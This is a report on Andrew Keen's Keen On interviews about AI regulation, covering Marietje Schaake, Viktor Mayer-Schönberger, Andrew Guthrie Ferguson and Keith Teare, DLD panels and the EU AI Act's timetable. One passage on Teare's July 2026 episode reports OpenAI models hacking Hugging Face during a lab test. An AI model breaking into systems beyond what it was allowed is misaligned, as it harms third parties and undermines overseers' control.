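# Andrew Keen's Keen On interviews on AI law and governance

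## The show, its host and its guests from AI policy

Andrew Keen is a British-American writer and broadcaster who made his name as a critic of the internet. Since 2010 he has interviewed people about technology and politics on Keen On, a daily show now called Keen On America. In recent years some of his guests have argued about whether governments should regulate AI companies, whether Europe has regulated them the right way, and whether any government can keep up. These guests include a former member of the European Parliament, professors of law and regulation, and analysts from think tanks that advise governments.

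### From attacking the internet to repairing it

Keen, a Londoner born around 1960, studied history at the University of London and political science at Berkeley, then taught at three universities in Massachusetts. In 1995 he went into business in Silicon Valley with Audiocafe.com, an internet start-up funded by Intel and the software firm SAP. It folded in April 2000, and a few years later he began criticizing the technology industry.

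In a 2006 magazine essay, Keen compared Web 2.0, the wave of sites whose users supply the content, to Marx's vision of communist society, because he thought both flattered the amateur. In his first book, *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007), he argued that free material from bloggers and Wikipedia editors was ruining the people who make music, news and books for a living, and that those professions would be gone in 25 years if this continued. *Digital Vertigo* (2012) was about social networks, which Keen likened to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard can watch any inmate at any time. *The Internet Is Not the Answer* (2015) was more about economics, particularly the monopoly power of companies such as Amazon and Apple. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, who did much to popularise the term Web 2.0, said in 2008 that Keen was only looking for an angle that would sell a book.

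Keen changed direction in his fourth book, *How to Fix the Future*, which is about how societies repaired the damage of the Industrial Revolution and whether they could do the same again. Humanity in Action, a non-profit that also carries his interview series *How to Fix Democracy*, dates the book to February 2018. Keen names five tools: regulation, competition from new companies, social responsibility, education, and the choices of workers and consumers. A guest who argues for AI law on his show is therefore talking to a host who has already accepted in print that law is part of the answer, but doubts that it is all of it.

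Keen's wife, Cassandra Knight, is Google's vice-president of litigation and discovery, which he disclosed in the biography under his interview with Marietje Schaake, the former European legislator. The connection is relevant to listeners because several of his guests want tougher laws for companies like Google. Nothing in the surviving record suggests that it softened his questions.

### From a weekly debate to a daily podcast

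Keen On began as one of six programmes on TechCrunch TV, the video arm of a technology news blog. At the launch in June 2010, the network produced about 40 minutes of video a day, and Tubefilter (2010), a trade site for web video, described Keen On as a weekly debate show. Keen later took the show to Techonomy, a media and events company. Worth reported that in the first episode there, the biographer Walter Isaacson discussed *The Innovators*, his history of the computer age.

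The show has since become daily, weekends included. ivy.fm's *Podcasts about Andrew Keen*, a directory page, lists eleven episodes for the eleven days from 5 to 15 June 2026, each 38 to 65 minutes long. The total is less certain. In *Keen On America* in April 2026, Keen gave it as "nearly 2,900 episodes". Keen On's *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?*, from late July, was number 2984, and at one a day he would have passed 3,000 in August. Pod Engine's *Keen On*, another directory page, listed only 2,296 in October, but the podcast feed it tracks starts in April 2022 and omits the show's first twelve years.

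Most of the eleven episodes in Keen On's June run are about subjects unrelated to AI policy, such as Independence Day speeches, a Brooklyn childhood, looted Cambodian statues and Bobby Kennedy. Three touch on who should control AI or own its profits, and two of those are conversations with Keith Teare.

Keen publishes show notes with each episode, which give his own summary of the conversation. Some included a list of five "takeaways" as early as February 2025, but most of the notes in his *Keen On America* listing from early 2026 are a single paragraph with no list. By April 2026 the heading "Five Takeaways" had become standard.

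### Who comes to talk about AI policy

Few of the guests are former legislators. Schaake, the clearest case, sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019, where she worked on trade, foreign affairs and technology. She then became a fellow at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI. She knows how EU laws are made, but she left Parliament two years before the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, so she has no record as a legislator to defend on it.

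Professors of law and regulation are more common among the guests. Keen talked to Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, professor of internet governance at Oxford, about regulating companies such as OpenAI. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, of George Washington University, studies what happens when police and prosecutors get data from phones, cars and even pacemakers.

Other guests are analysts. Jack Watling researches land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, and advises governments on security. Jamie Metzl is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. Marta Mucznik works in Brussels for the International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars. Keen met her at Digital Life Design (DLD), an annual technology conference in Munich where he moderates panels and records episodes. Eight of the twenty episodes in the early-2026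 listing came from DLD.

All of these six people except Mucznik had a book to discuss. An author on a book tour has thought about the book's thesis for years, but that thesis may not be about AI, which affects how much weight the author's remarks on AI deserve. Watling's *Statecraft* is about how states use power, and he discussed AI companies because Keen asked about them, so his answer is an informed aside. Schaake's *The Tech Coup*, by contrast, is entirely about technology companies and government.

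None of these guests currently votes on AI laws or enforces them. Three searches for AI episodes with serving legislators (members of the US Congress, the California congressman Ro Khanna, and members of the European Parliament) found none, and 38 sets of show notes from early 2026, April and June list no serving legislator or regulator as a guest. Such episodes may well exist, since the 38 sets are little more than one per cent of the catalogue and none of the searches looked for state legislators or agency officials. Other podcasts do interview such guests. In 2023, Alexandra Geese, a sitting member of the European Parliament, explained the EU AI Act on Eye on AI while the institutions were still negotiating its text.

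### Keith Teare, the regular critic of regulation

The guest heard most often on these questions is Keith Teare, a British-American entrepreneur and investor rather than a policymaker. He co-founded TechCrunch and publishes *That Was The Week*, a technology newsletter that he and Keen discuss in a weekly Keen On episode of the same name. He has a doctorate from the University of Kent, on why capitalism never stands still, and was once involved in communist politics. In 1994 he opened what he describes as the world's first internet café.

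Teare thinks regulators are too slow and too protective. In the July 2026 episode, according to Keen On, he complained that officials like Lina Khan, who ran the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, treat consumers as children. He also pointed out that when OpenAI's models had just hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a lab test, the company caught, stopped and reported the intrusion faster than any regulator could have. He may be right about speed, but the example is weaker as a case against regulation. A legal duty to report such incidents would not have slowed the company down, and it would also bind a company that preferred to keep quiet.

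Teare's position on the show gives his views an advantage that has little to do with their merit. Schaake or Mayer-Schönberger gets an hour or so to set out a case for regulation, while Teare is back the next weekend and can draw on the latest news. Keen argues with him a good deal, but judging how well he argues would require a transcript.

### What a transcript shows and show notes leave out

Keen advertises himself as asking "sharper or more impertinent questions" than anyone else. For many episodes, the free text doesn't include his questions. Pod Engine has transcripts for 1,034 of the 2,296 episodes in its feed, but readers need a paid plan to see them in full.

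Anyone can read Keen's conversation with Teare from 15 February 2025. That week the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, had told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety, and Teare had called the speech "a breath of fresh air". Keen (2025) published five takeaways from the conversation above the full transcript, but they don't quite match it.

The first takeaway credits Vance with having "prompted European regulators to pull back on some restrictions". As evidence, it says that the EU dropped a planned directive on liability for harm done by AI and that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute. In the transcript, Keen puts this to Teare as proof that the speech was having an impact. Teare had said something similar a few minutes earlier, but he now replies, "I wouldn't give too much credit just to the speech," and calls the speech a symptom of a wider change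 of mood. His caution was justified, because the European Commission announced on 11 February, the same day Vance spoke, that it would withdraw the directive. The takeaways give the stronger claim and leave out Teare's qualification.

The list also leaves out Keen's objections. When Teare said that the spirit of the age now favoured technology, Keen replied that Teare was speaking from Palo Alto, "where that's always been the zeitgeist", and that universities and publishers leaned the other way. Keen also asked why an America First politician would want Europe to have strong AI companies of its own. In reply, Teare, who had just praised Vance's speech, conceded that Vance probably didn't expect any European company to compete and that the speech was mostly about opening a market for American ones.

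In this transcript, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek appears as "DeepSea", and at one point a reply by Teare is merged with Keen's question. Mistakes like these are easy to spot and mostly harmless.

Only notes on the Watling interview of June 2026 were available for this report. The show's own page for the episode, *No Statecraft for Old Men*, has a quotation from Watling and three paragraphs by Keen. The copy on ivy.fm adds five takeaways, one of which paraphrases a question about whether OpenAI and its rival Anthropic could become geopolitical players, more powerful than middle-sized states such as Brazil or Japan. Watling said no, because the US government "can break them in an instant", and compared the companies to the Russian oligarchs of the 1990s, who thought money would make them independent of the state. The notes include his conclusion in his own words, but not whether Keen challenged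 the comparison. The takeaway ends with a pun about Trumpian power trumping Trumpian money and the remark that it "lands perfectly", but it is unclear which of the two men made the pun.

Some notes hold even less. Those for Mayer-Schönberger consist of one sentence about the conversation and a long biography.

AI may have written some of the summaries, and Keen may have checked them only as time allowed. In the February 2025 transcript he said of AI that he was "using it more and more to summarize these conversations", which spared him a large editorial staff. In June 2026, in *Payback’s a Bitch, Baby!*, Keen told his audience that Teare had run the previous week's show with an AI imitation of Keen as host, which Keen thought sounded more interesting than he did. At least one episode therefore can't show how Keen presses his guests, because he wasn't in it.

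A direct quotation in the notes is therefore decent evidence of what a guest said, and a takeaway is weaker evidence. A guest's book contains the full argument but doesn't show what the guest was willing to defend or concede in an interview with Keen.

### The laws they argue about

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It sorts uses into four levels of risk, which Geese went through on Eye on AI. The Act bans uses at the highest level, including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats, live facial recognition by police in public places. Fines for breaking these bans run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

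Most of the paperwork applies to the next level down, the "high-risk" systems, which include those that sort job applicants, mark exams or decide who gets a loan. The maker of such a system must assess its dangers, keep records, test its accuracy and make sure a human can oversee it. The rules for chatbots and deepfakes mostly require disclosure, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or looking at something a machine made. Spam filters fall in the lowest category, which the Act barely regulates.

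General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, fit this scheme badly because the same model can write a poem or screen a job applicant, so lawmakers gave them separate rules. Developers must document how a model works, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk", its developer must also test for and reduce serious dangers, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to capture frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The EU has since delayed and changed parts of the Act.

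The United States has no equivalent. Its rules come from presidential orders, federal agencies and the states, and they often conflict. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. According to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed in December 2025 to replace the text of her state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, with SB 53's wording verbatim.

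Republicans in Congress had spent much of that year trying to stop states from regulating AI. As LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) recounts, the House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation in May as part of a budget bill, but Congress removed it, and in November party leaders tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. That also failed. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, which told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 stayed in force. By June 2026 the same administration was moving towards pre-release assessment, a government check of an AI model before its developer may release or sell it, and Keen and Teare were arguing about whether the AI companies had brought that on themselves.

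## The case for stronger law over technology companies

Three of Keen's guests, a former legislator and two professors, have argued on the show for more law over technology. They want different laws, and one worries more about the government than about technology companies.

### How governments lose control, according to Schaake

Schaake discussed *The Tech Coup* on Keen On in the last of that week's three critical interviews about the digital revolution. The earlier two were with Gary Marcus, on taming Silicon Valley's "AI barons", and Mark Weinstein, on reinventing social media. In Keen's summary, Schaake argues that technology companies used "innovation" as cover to resist regulation, then began to take power from governments. She proposes regulation and a "radical reinvention of government". The show notes include none of Keen's questions and don't explain what a reinvented government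 would do differently.

She gave a fuller account in an interview that Hendrix (2024) published as *Resisting the Tech Coup*. A public authority buys a company's product to do part of its job. The authority becomes locked in, and its staff gradually forget how that part of the job works. The company can then sell it something else by arguing that governments are "too stupid to understand the technology" and should buy the next solution off the market. The authority loses more of its knowledge with that purchase. Talented people go elsewhere, and the officials who remain are badly placed to write rules for a supplier they can't do without.

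Talk of innovation holds off the rules that might interrupt this cycle. Schaake remembers a blockchain summit on Richard Branson's private island, where investors promised that the technology would empower the powerless as long as governments stayed out of the way. Most of what they promised never happened. Many more of the promises made about AI have come true, so the story works better as a warning about lobbyists than about AI. In GZERO Media's *Is Silicon Valley eroding democracy?*, she argues more generally that rules sometimes produce innovation, as sustainability targets did with electric cars. Where they don't, she accepts that innovation "may have to suffer a little bit" for the sake of fundamental rights or national security.

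One of the book's examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which Ukraine's army came to rely on after Russia invaded in 2022. According to Kolbe-Guyot in *Book Review*, Schaake argues that a single company could switch off the service without any democratic process, and that people would die as a result. This is good evidence of dependence but weaker evidence of a coup, because Ukraine had no satellite internet of its own for Musk to take over. Schaake also blames elected leaders for much of the problem, and in most of her cases a government signed the contract willingly.

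### What she would change

Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Tech Coup* describes a "public accountability extension" as her most promising remedy. Under it, any transparency or accountability law that binds a government body would also bind a company doing that body's work. For example, if a ministry hired a firm to decide who gets a benefit, a journalist could demand records from the firm just as from the ministry.

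Schaake also wants a pause between inventing a product and selling it. In the book, she proposes requiring companies to tell the authorities, in confidence, which planned products lack enough research on possible harms. An independent board of experts would decide whether to hold a product back, and academics would get access to test it. She was more cautious in McKinsey's *Author Talks*, where she proposed learning from the EU's precautionary principle rather than applying it to AI in full, though even this softer version resembles pre-release assessment.

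She would also ban commercial spyware and outlaw data brokers, the firms that buy and sell personal information. Technology companies that have become "too big to fail", such as the large cloud providers, would have extra duties, much as big banks do.

She doesn't explain how to get any of this passed. Stanford Social Innovation Review makes this complaint, and it is a fair one for the United States, where many voters doubt that regulation can be competent.

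### Her view since Trump's return

In 2024 Schaake had some hope for the United States. She told Hendrix that Congress was stuck, but that foreigners underestimated what American courts, federal agencies and state legislatures could do. By October 2025 she had lost most of that hope. In Radsch and Schaake's *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (2025), a podcast interview for the Brookings Institution, she said that the US was "no longer participating" in efforts to govern AI and that its technology companies had openly sided with the president.

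She has therefore turned to Europe and to digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or region to run and govern its digital systems without depending on foreign companies or governments. She thinks European governments talk about this far more than they act on it. They buy so much American technology, she says, that their taxpayers are "feeding the monster that's attacking them". She wants governments to use those purchases as leverage, with new criteria for awarding contracts and for cancelling existing ones.

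Sovereignty also requires Europe to enforce the laws it already has, whoever objects. Here she saw one encouraging sign: American companies had signed up to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the EU AI Act. She is not a neutral judge of that code. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) lists her as chair of the working group on how companies should govern the most serious risks, one of the four groups that drafted the code.

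In *Scaling Laws*, Klonick, Frazier and Schaake (May 2026) discussed Schaake's fear that a "rule of code" is replacing the rule of law. Europe's record since then is mixed by her standard. On 23 July the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms (World Commerce Review, *Europe's regulatory double bind*). Four days later a regulation took effect that postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 (Washington Examiner, *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*). Schaake had said that doubt about whether Europe would enforce its laws was itself corrosive, and a postponement six days before the deadline can only add to that doubt.

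### Mayer-Schönberger's guardrails

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger starts from individual decisions rather than the balance of power between companies and states. Keen interviewed him shortly before he and Urs Gasser published *Guardrails* (2024). The episode's title, *How to protect our all-too-human superpower of creative thinking*, suggests that he wanted regulation to protect people's ability to think creatively.

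A guardrail, in the book's sense, is anything a society puts in place, such as a law or a social norm, to shape people's decisions without making those decisions for them. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger think a good guardrail leaves the individual a real choice, accounts for society's interests, and can change when circumstances do. They reject the idea that technology should step in wherever people decide badly. *Guardrails for the Future of AI with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger* (2024), a later podcast interview, keeps the term close to its literal meaning of a barrier that drivers rarely touch but need when they lose control.

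AI companies use "guardrail" to mean something quite different, such as the filter OpenAI uses to stop ChatGPT from answering dangerous questions. By Mayer-Schönberger's criteria, this filter is a poor guardrail because a private company decides where to put it and the user has no say. A rule about how people use the model would fit his principles better. For instance, if a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, the law could require that a loan officer sees the reasons for a recommendation and is free to reject it. The EU AI Act similarly requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

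This approach has two weaknesses. People who are busy or unsure tend to accept what a machine recommends, so the officer may not really be making a choice. It also does little to prevent the worst misuse. When a user asks for help with a biological weapon, OpenAI's crude filter does more good than a rule that respects the user's judgement.

In an earlier Keen On interview about his book *Access Rules*, Mayer-Schönberger proposed a remedy aimed more directly at the companies' power. Lit Hub's *Why Free Access Is the Key to Fixing Big Tech Monopolies* presents it as opening the largest companies' data to everyone else. For AI, this would mean more competitors for OpenAI. That is a different goal from safer products and could work against it, since more companies could build powerful models.

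### Ferguson's tyrant test

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a former public defender, talked to Keen in February 2026 about his book *Your Data Will Be Used Against You*. In *Your Data Will Now Be Used Against You*, Keen (2026) quotes him as saying that "every smart device you own is a surveillance device" and describes a future in which both Silicon Valley and the police track everything people do. Here Keen blames the companies more than Ferguson seems to. In his notes on the interview chapter headed "Regulating Government, Not Google", Keen writes that Ferguson concentrates on keeping personal data out of court, not off corporate servers.

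Ferguson's main example is a man whose house burned down. According to Back in America, another podcast that interviewed Ferguson, the man told police that he had run through the flames saving his belongings. Detectives then obtained data from his pacemaker. His heart rate didn't fit his account, and prosecutors used it against him in an arson and insurance fraud case.

Most people will probably feel that the system worked. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally satisfy it by persuading a judge that they have good reason to search. But people can't leave a pacemaker at home as they can a phone. If a warrant is enough for police to obtain a person's heartbeat data, it is hard to think of any data they couldn't obtain with one.

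To decide what the law should be instead, Ferguson proposes a "tyrant test", in which lawmakers imagine the worst possible leader with access to people's most intimate information and design protections for that case. In the pacemaker case, they would imagine an official looking for the president's enemies in place of the detective. The same heart data might help the official work out who was awake and agitated on the night of a protest. A warrant is little protection if the official's colleagues apply for it and a judge loyal to the president signs it.

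Ferguson discusses two stronger protections. He considered with Keen whether some kinds of data deserve a legal privilege like the one that covers confidential relationships. A full privilege would keep the jury from hearing about the man's heart rate. In Legal Talk Network's *Your Household Devices Are Tracking You but Who Else Is Watching* (2026), he offers the Wiretap Act as a model. That 1968 law lets police tap a phone only for certain serious crimes, and only after they show that ordinary methods have failed or would fail. Arson might well be serious enough, but the detectives would first have had to try questioning witnesses and examining the ashes.

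Either rule would let some guilty people go free. In *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination*, Ferguson accepts that data from smart devices will solve crimes, so he is knowingly asking the public to give up some convictions to protect itself from a kind of government it may never have.

AI makes it riskier to go without strong legal protections. Cities have had cameras for decades, but nobody had time to watch all the footage. Software can now search it for one face or one car, and Keen and Ferguson discussed police centres that combine many such feeds with little oversight. They also discussed tools that draft police reports from body-camera audio. *How to Apply the 'Tyrant Test' to Technology* (Hendrix, 2026) counts more than 200 AI uses in place or in development at the Department of Homeland Security, almost 40% more than six months earlier. At least 23 of them identify people by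 their faces or other physical traits.

These figures also show a gap in Ferguson's approach. Keeping data out of criminal trials does little for someone facing deportation, because the US Supreme Court held in 1984 that immigration hearings may generally use evidence officers obtained illegally. A real tyrant might ignore the courts and take what he wanted from the companies' servers. Lawmakers who took the test seriously would have to limit what Google collects as well as what the police may use.

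### Where Schaake and Ferguson part

Schaake's remedies assume a government that is weak but well-meaning. She told Hendrix in 2024 that laws on technology should set out principles and leave more to the discretion of the bodies that enforce them. Under Ferguson's test, that discretion is the danger. If a board can hold back any product it considers under-researched, a vindictive president could use it against companies that had annoyed him. Schaake herself gave evidence for this worry in the Brookings interview, when she complained that Trump was intervening personally in American businesses, taking stakes in them and "forcing a sale to a friend".

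Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything, shows most clearly how Schaake and Ferguson differ. Schaake objects that a private company, NSO Group, makes and sells it. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports her as arguing that it would be a valuable weapon against terrorists if MI6 or the CIA had developed it under existing privacy laws. Pegasus would fail Ferguson's test whoever made it, because under that test the worst imaginable leader would control the CIA.

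Schaake and Ferguson are closer on practical measures and could support many of the same bills. Schaake would restrict the use of personal data for facial recognition, and her ban on data brokers would stop police from buying information they would otherwise need a warrant to get. She also suspects that some politicians are lenient with technology companies because they want to use the same tools to spy on citizens. But Ferguson's test is the better guide to how much power a new AI regulator should have, because the agency would outlast the government that created it.

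### Do officials know enough to regulate AI?

The most serious objection to stronger law is that officials know too little to regulate AI and can't move fast enough to keep up with it. Europe's experience is better evidence for this than the favourite anecdotes, such as the US senator who called the internet "a series of tubes" in 2006. Schaake recalls that when work on the EU AI Act began, critics said it was far too early, and by the time lawmakers finished, people worried that the law was already lagging behind. The EU's new AI Office then struggled to find skilled people and pay them enough. In October 2026, Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, was still asking whether regulators had the resources to enforce the Act.

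Schaake has several replies, all from interviews outside Keen On. She says companies have encouraged the belief that governments are incompetent because that belief helps them sell their products and avoid rules. That may explain how the problem arose, but it doesn't give officials back the relevant knowledge they have lost.

Her practical proposal is a technology expert service for parliaments. She told McKinsey that in her ten years as a legislator, every proposal and amendment went through the European Parliament's independent legal service, which was open to members of all parties. A similar team of technologists would give lawmakers a source of advice other than lobbyists. The proposal is cheap and sensible, and the US Congress once had a similar service, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Its closure suggests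 that such a service is easier to set up than to keep. An advisory service would also not help the AI Office compete with AI companies for staff.

She argues that laws should rest on lasting principles such as non-discrimination and transparency, so that regulators can act on a new technology without waiting for a new statute. This works well for familiar harms, since a regulator doesn't need an AI law to pursue an employer whose software rejects women. It works less well for unfamiliar ones, because officials can't learn from a general principle how to test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

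Mayer-Schönberger, like Schaake, prefers adaptable rules, but no reply of his to the objection survives from Keen On. Ferguson's proposals avoid part of the objection, because a judge can exclude pacemaker data without understanding how a pacemaker or a language model works. Courts are slow, however. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States*, one of the cases Keen lists with the episode, that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's locations. The records in that case were from 2010 and 2011.

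## Europe's AI rules and its lag behind the United States and China

Schaake wants Europe to enforce its technology laws, but Keith Teare thinks those laws are the reason Europe has so few big technology companies. He held this view well before J. D. Vance said something similar in Paris. In the summer of 2024, after a trip to Paris and London, Teare asked in his newsletter whether Europe was dying. According to Keen, he blamed the "regulatory bureaucratic state" for killing innovation there and warned that the United States would soon follow.

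### Keen questions Teare about the Vance speech

Keen began the episode of 15 February 2025 by asking Teare what he admired about Vance's speech. Teare replied that Europeans still discussed AI mainly as a danger. He said that most American AI products "are not even launched in Europe" because they have to get through layers of regulation first, and that Vance had told the regulators directly how self-destructive this was.

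That answer exaggerates, because Europeans could already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some products arrived late, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act when it held back its AI features for the iPhone in 2024. The EU AI Act can't have delayed much before that answer, because its first rules, a set of bans and a duty to teach staff about AI, had applied for less than two weeks, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

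When Keen asked why a nationalist would want Europe to develop, Teare conceded that Vance was mainly after a market for American companies. He called the speech "an economic speech masquerading as a policy speech". This is the best answer in the conversation, and it undoes much of his praise. If Vance expects Europe to lose under lighter rules, his speech is no reason to think lighter rules would help Europe catch up. Europeans might still gain as customers by getting better tools sooner, but Teare didn't argue that.

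Keen asked whether Europe could turn to Chinese AI companies instead, and whether Vance had warned against it. Teare answered only the second question, saying that Vance had warned about "dictatorships" without naming China. He did not say whether Chinese suppliers would be good for Europe. That matters to his case because opening a market to everyone is a different policy from opening it only to Americans.

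Teare then said that American confidence came from weakness, since the country was in economic decline relative to China: "America is the next Europe. China is the next America." In another episode, according to Keen, he said that the centre of world innovation had already moved to China. That claim is hard to reconcile with his blaming regulation for Europe's troubles. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register a public chatbot with the government before launching it, which is stricter than anything in the EU AI Act. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 nevertheless counted 15 notable models from China in 2024 and three from Europe.

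Keen asked how Teare, a former communist activist, had come to agree with Vance. Teare said Vance was an economic progressive because he wanted growth, which makes people's lives better. Keen objected that by this definition everyone is a progressive. Teare answered that few politicians can deliver growth, and compared a European GDP per head of $35,000 with an American one of $85,000. Keen called the gap "an astonishing shift."

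Teare's American figure is right, but his European one is too low. The World Bank puts the EU's GDP per head in 2024 at about $43,000, or a little over $60,000 after adjusting for Europe's lower prices. On the adjusted measure, Europeans produce nearly 30% less per head than Americans, while Teare's numbers imply almost 60% less.

Near the end, Keen read out a criticism by Albert Wenger, a partner at the investment firm Union Square Ventures, who thought the speech mistook jingoism for leadership. Keen assumed that Teare would disagree, but Teare agreed and called the American framing "entirely jingoistic". Teare had earlier called the speech a "breath of fresh air". By this point he had also described it as a sales pitch and a sign of weakness, and he was praising little beyond its optimism.

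Keen's last question about Europe was whether the period of "regulatory capture" was over. Teare talked about Elizabeth Warren, the US senator, and never returned to Europe. The question was muddled, because regulatory capture normally means that an industry controls the agency meant to police it, and Keen applied the term to Lina Khan, whom the industry loathed. Vance had made a serious point in Paris about capture in the normal sense, that big companies may ask for safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. That is probably the best argument a European start-up has against the EU AI Act, but neither Keen nor Teare discussed it.

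Teare answered Keen's question about Vance's motives, but Keen never asked which European rules do the damage or how much they do, and Teare didn't say. In the other episode, about Brussels's treatment of Apple and Google, Keen took the opposite side and predicted that Europe would eventually produce competitive technology companies as it became independent of Washington in defence. In his summary, he compares armies with companies but doesn't explain where the companies would come from.

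### Three other explanations from Munich

At the DLD conference in January 2026, Keen asked several speakers why Europe was falling behind. AI law is not the main cause in any of the three explanations below.

Marta Mucznik attributes Europe's lag to its failure to project power. In Keen's summary of her argument, Europe invented the modern state, then left its security to NATO and the United States for decades and forgot how to use force or even talk about it. She warned that the gap with the US and China would keep growing until European politicians relearned that "projecting power is the language of today's world". Mucznik studies EU foreign policy and the war in Ukraine, so her expertise applies most directly to defence. Her argument could support either side of the debate over AI rules, because a government that wants power might scrap them to help its companies grow or enforce them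 on American companies despite threats from Washington. The notes don't record which she would choose.

Keen asked Carl Benedikt Frey, a Swedish economic historian at Oxford, whether it was "game over" for Europe in its competition with American and Chinese technology companies. Frey said not yet, but close. He said Europe needs a true single market for services. Goods already cross European borders fairly easily, but a company that sells health advice or insurance, with or without AI, may face new licences, consumer rules and regulators in each country. An American start-up can reach about 340 million people in one language and under many of the same rules, and it can use the revenue to pay for its next model. Frey thinks the obstacle is a lack of political will, because governments would have to give up national rules that protect local firms.

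Keen described his conversation with John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*, as the most optimistic of the series. Thornhill conceded that Europe's rules are complex and that "late-stage capital is thin", meaning the money a company needs to hire hundreds of people and expand abroad once its product works. But he saw resilient founders in London, Berlin, Stockholm, Tallinn, Lisbon and a reviving Paris, and thought Europe might finally turn its research into business in fields such as synthetic biology and materials science. Thornhill also founded Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, so he knows many founders and may be sympathetic to them.

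Thornhill says these founders are building global companies and do not want to be "European champions". That could be a problem for Europe, because even very resilient founders may leave. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, reported to the European Commission in 2024 that Europeans had founded 147 start-ups worth over a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021, and that 40 of them had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

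### Two panels that Keen moderated

Keen has also moderated two DLD panels on regulation, neither of which was a Keen On episode. The first took place in January 2024, a month after the EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act. DLD's *The Fine Balance of Regulation & Innovation* lists Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament; Jonas Andrulis of the German AI company Aleph Alpha; Philipp Justus, who runs Google's business in Central Europe; and the investor Ludwig Ensthaler. The panel gave Keen a rare chance to question a serving legislator. Keen's biography, which DLD printed beside Justus's, doesn't mention his wife's job at Google.

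The page does not describe the discussion, but some of the speakers' views are recorded elsewhere. Maydell helped draft the Act, according to DLD's *Video Archive*, and gave a separate talk at the conference on how the deal came about. Her stated priorities include innovation and support for entrepreneurs, so she was not an obvious opponent of the businessmen speaking with her. Justus's own opinion of the Act is harder to find, but his employer signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025 while warning that both the code and the Act could slow AI down in Europe.

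Andrulis spoke more plainly in Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024), published that same month. He said the Act risked diverting founders' energy from innovation to compliance. He also worried that the largest technology companies would dominate AI, and he wanted governments to support smaller ones.

His company's experience suggests that money mattered more. Aleph Alpha had raised more than $500 million, a huge sum for a European start-up but about a twentieth of what Microsoft had reportedly promised OpenAI the year before. Later in 2024 it gave up competing on large language models, months before the Act's rules for such models began to apply in August 2025. Andrulis told Bloomberg that just having a European model was not enough of a business.

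The second panel, in January 2026, brought together Mucznik, Keri Grieman of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister. DLD says Grieman wrote a book on regulating AI in "high-risk civil applications" and McBride advises on how governments can use technology to become more competitive. Neither description includes an opinion of the Act, and Grieman's and McBride's jobs are weak evidence of their views on it.

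The organisers' framing had changed, though. DLD introduced the 2024 panel as a discussion of how much regulation AI needs and when laws start to get in the way. By 2026, the title was about accelerating "Europe's Competitive Future". The EU was changing its priorities in much the same way.

### The Act in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the EU AI Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. The table gives the resulting timetable.

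| Date | Rules that start to apply | Change made by the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans; staff training in AI | Weaker training duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | None to the date |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules above | Extra time for some older systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; marking of AI content by systems on sale before August | New ban; new deadline for marking |
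| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending | Originally 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Originally 2 August 2027 |

Everything down to the fourth row now applies, and the rules for frontier developers were not delayed. According to the European Commission, since August 2026 its AI Office can demand information about the most advanced models, test them, order a developer to reduce a risk, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. For now the office prefers what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", which it has been holding with developers since 2025.

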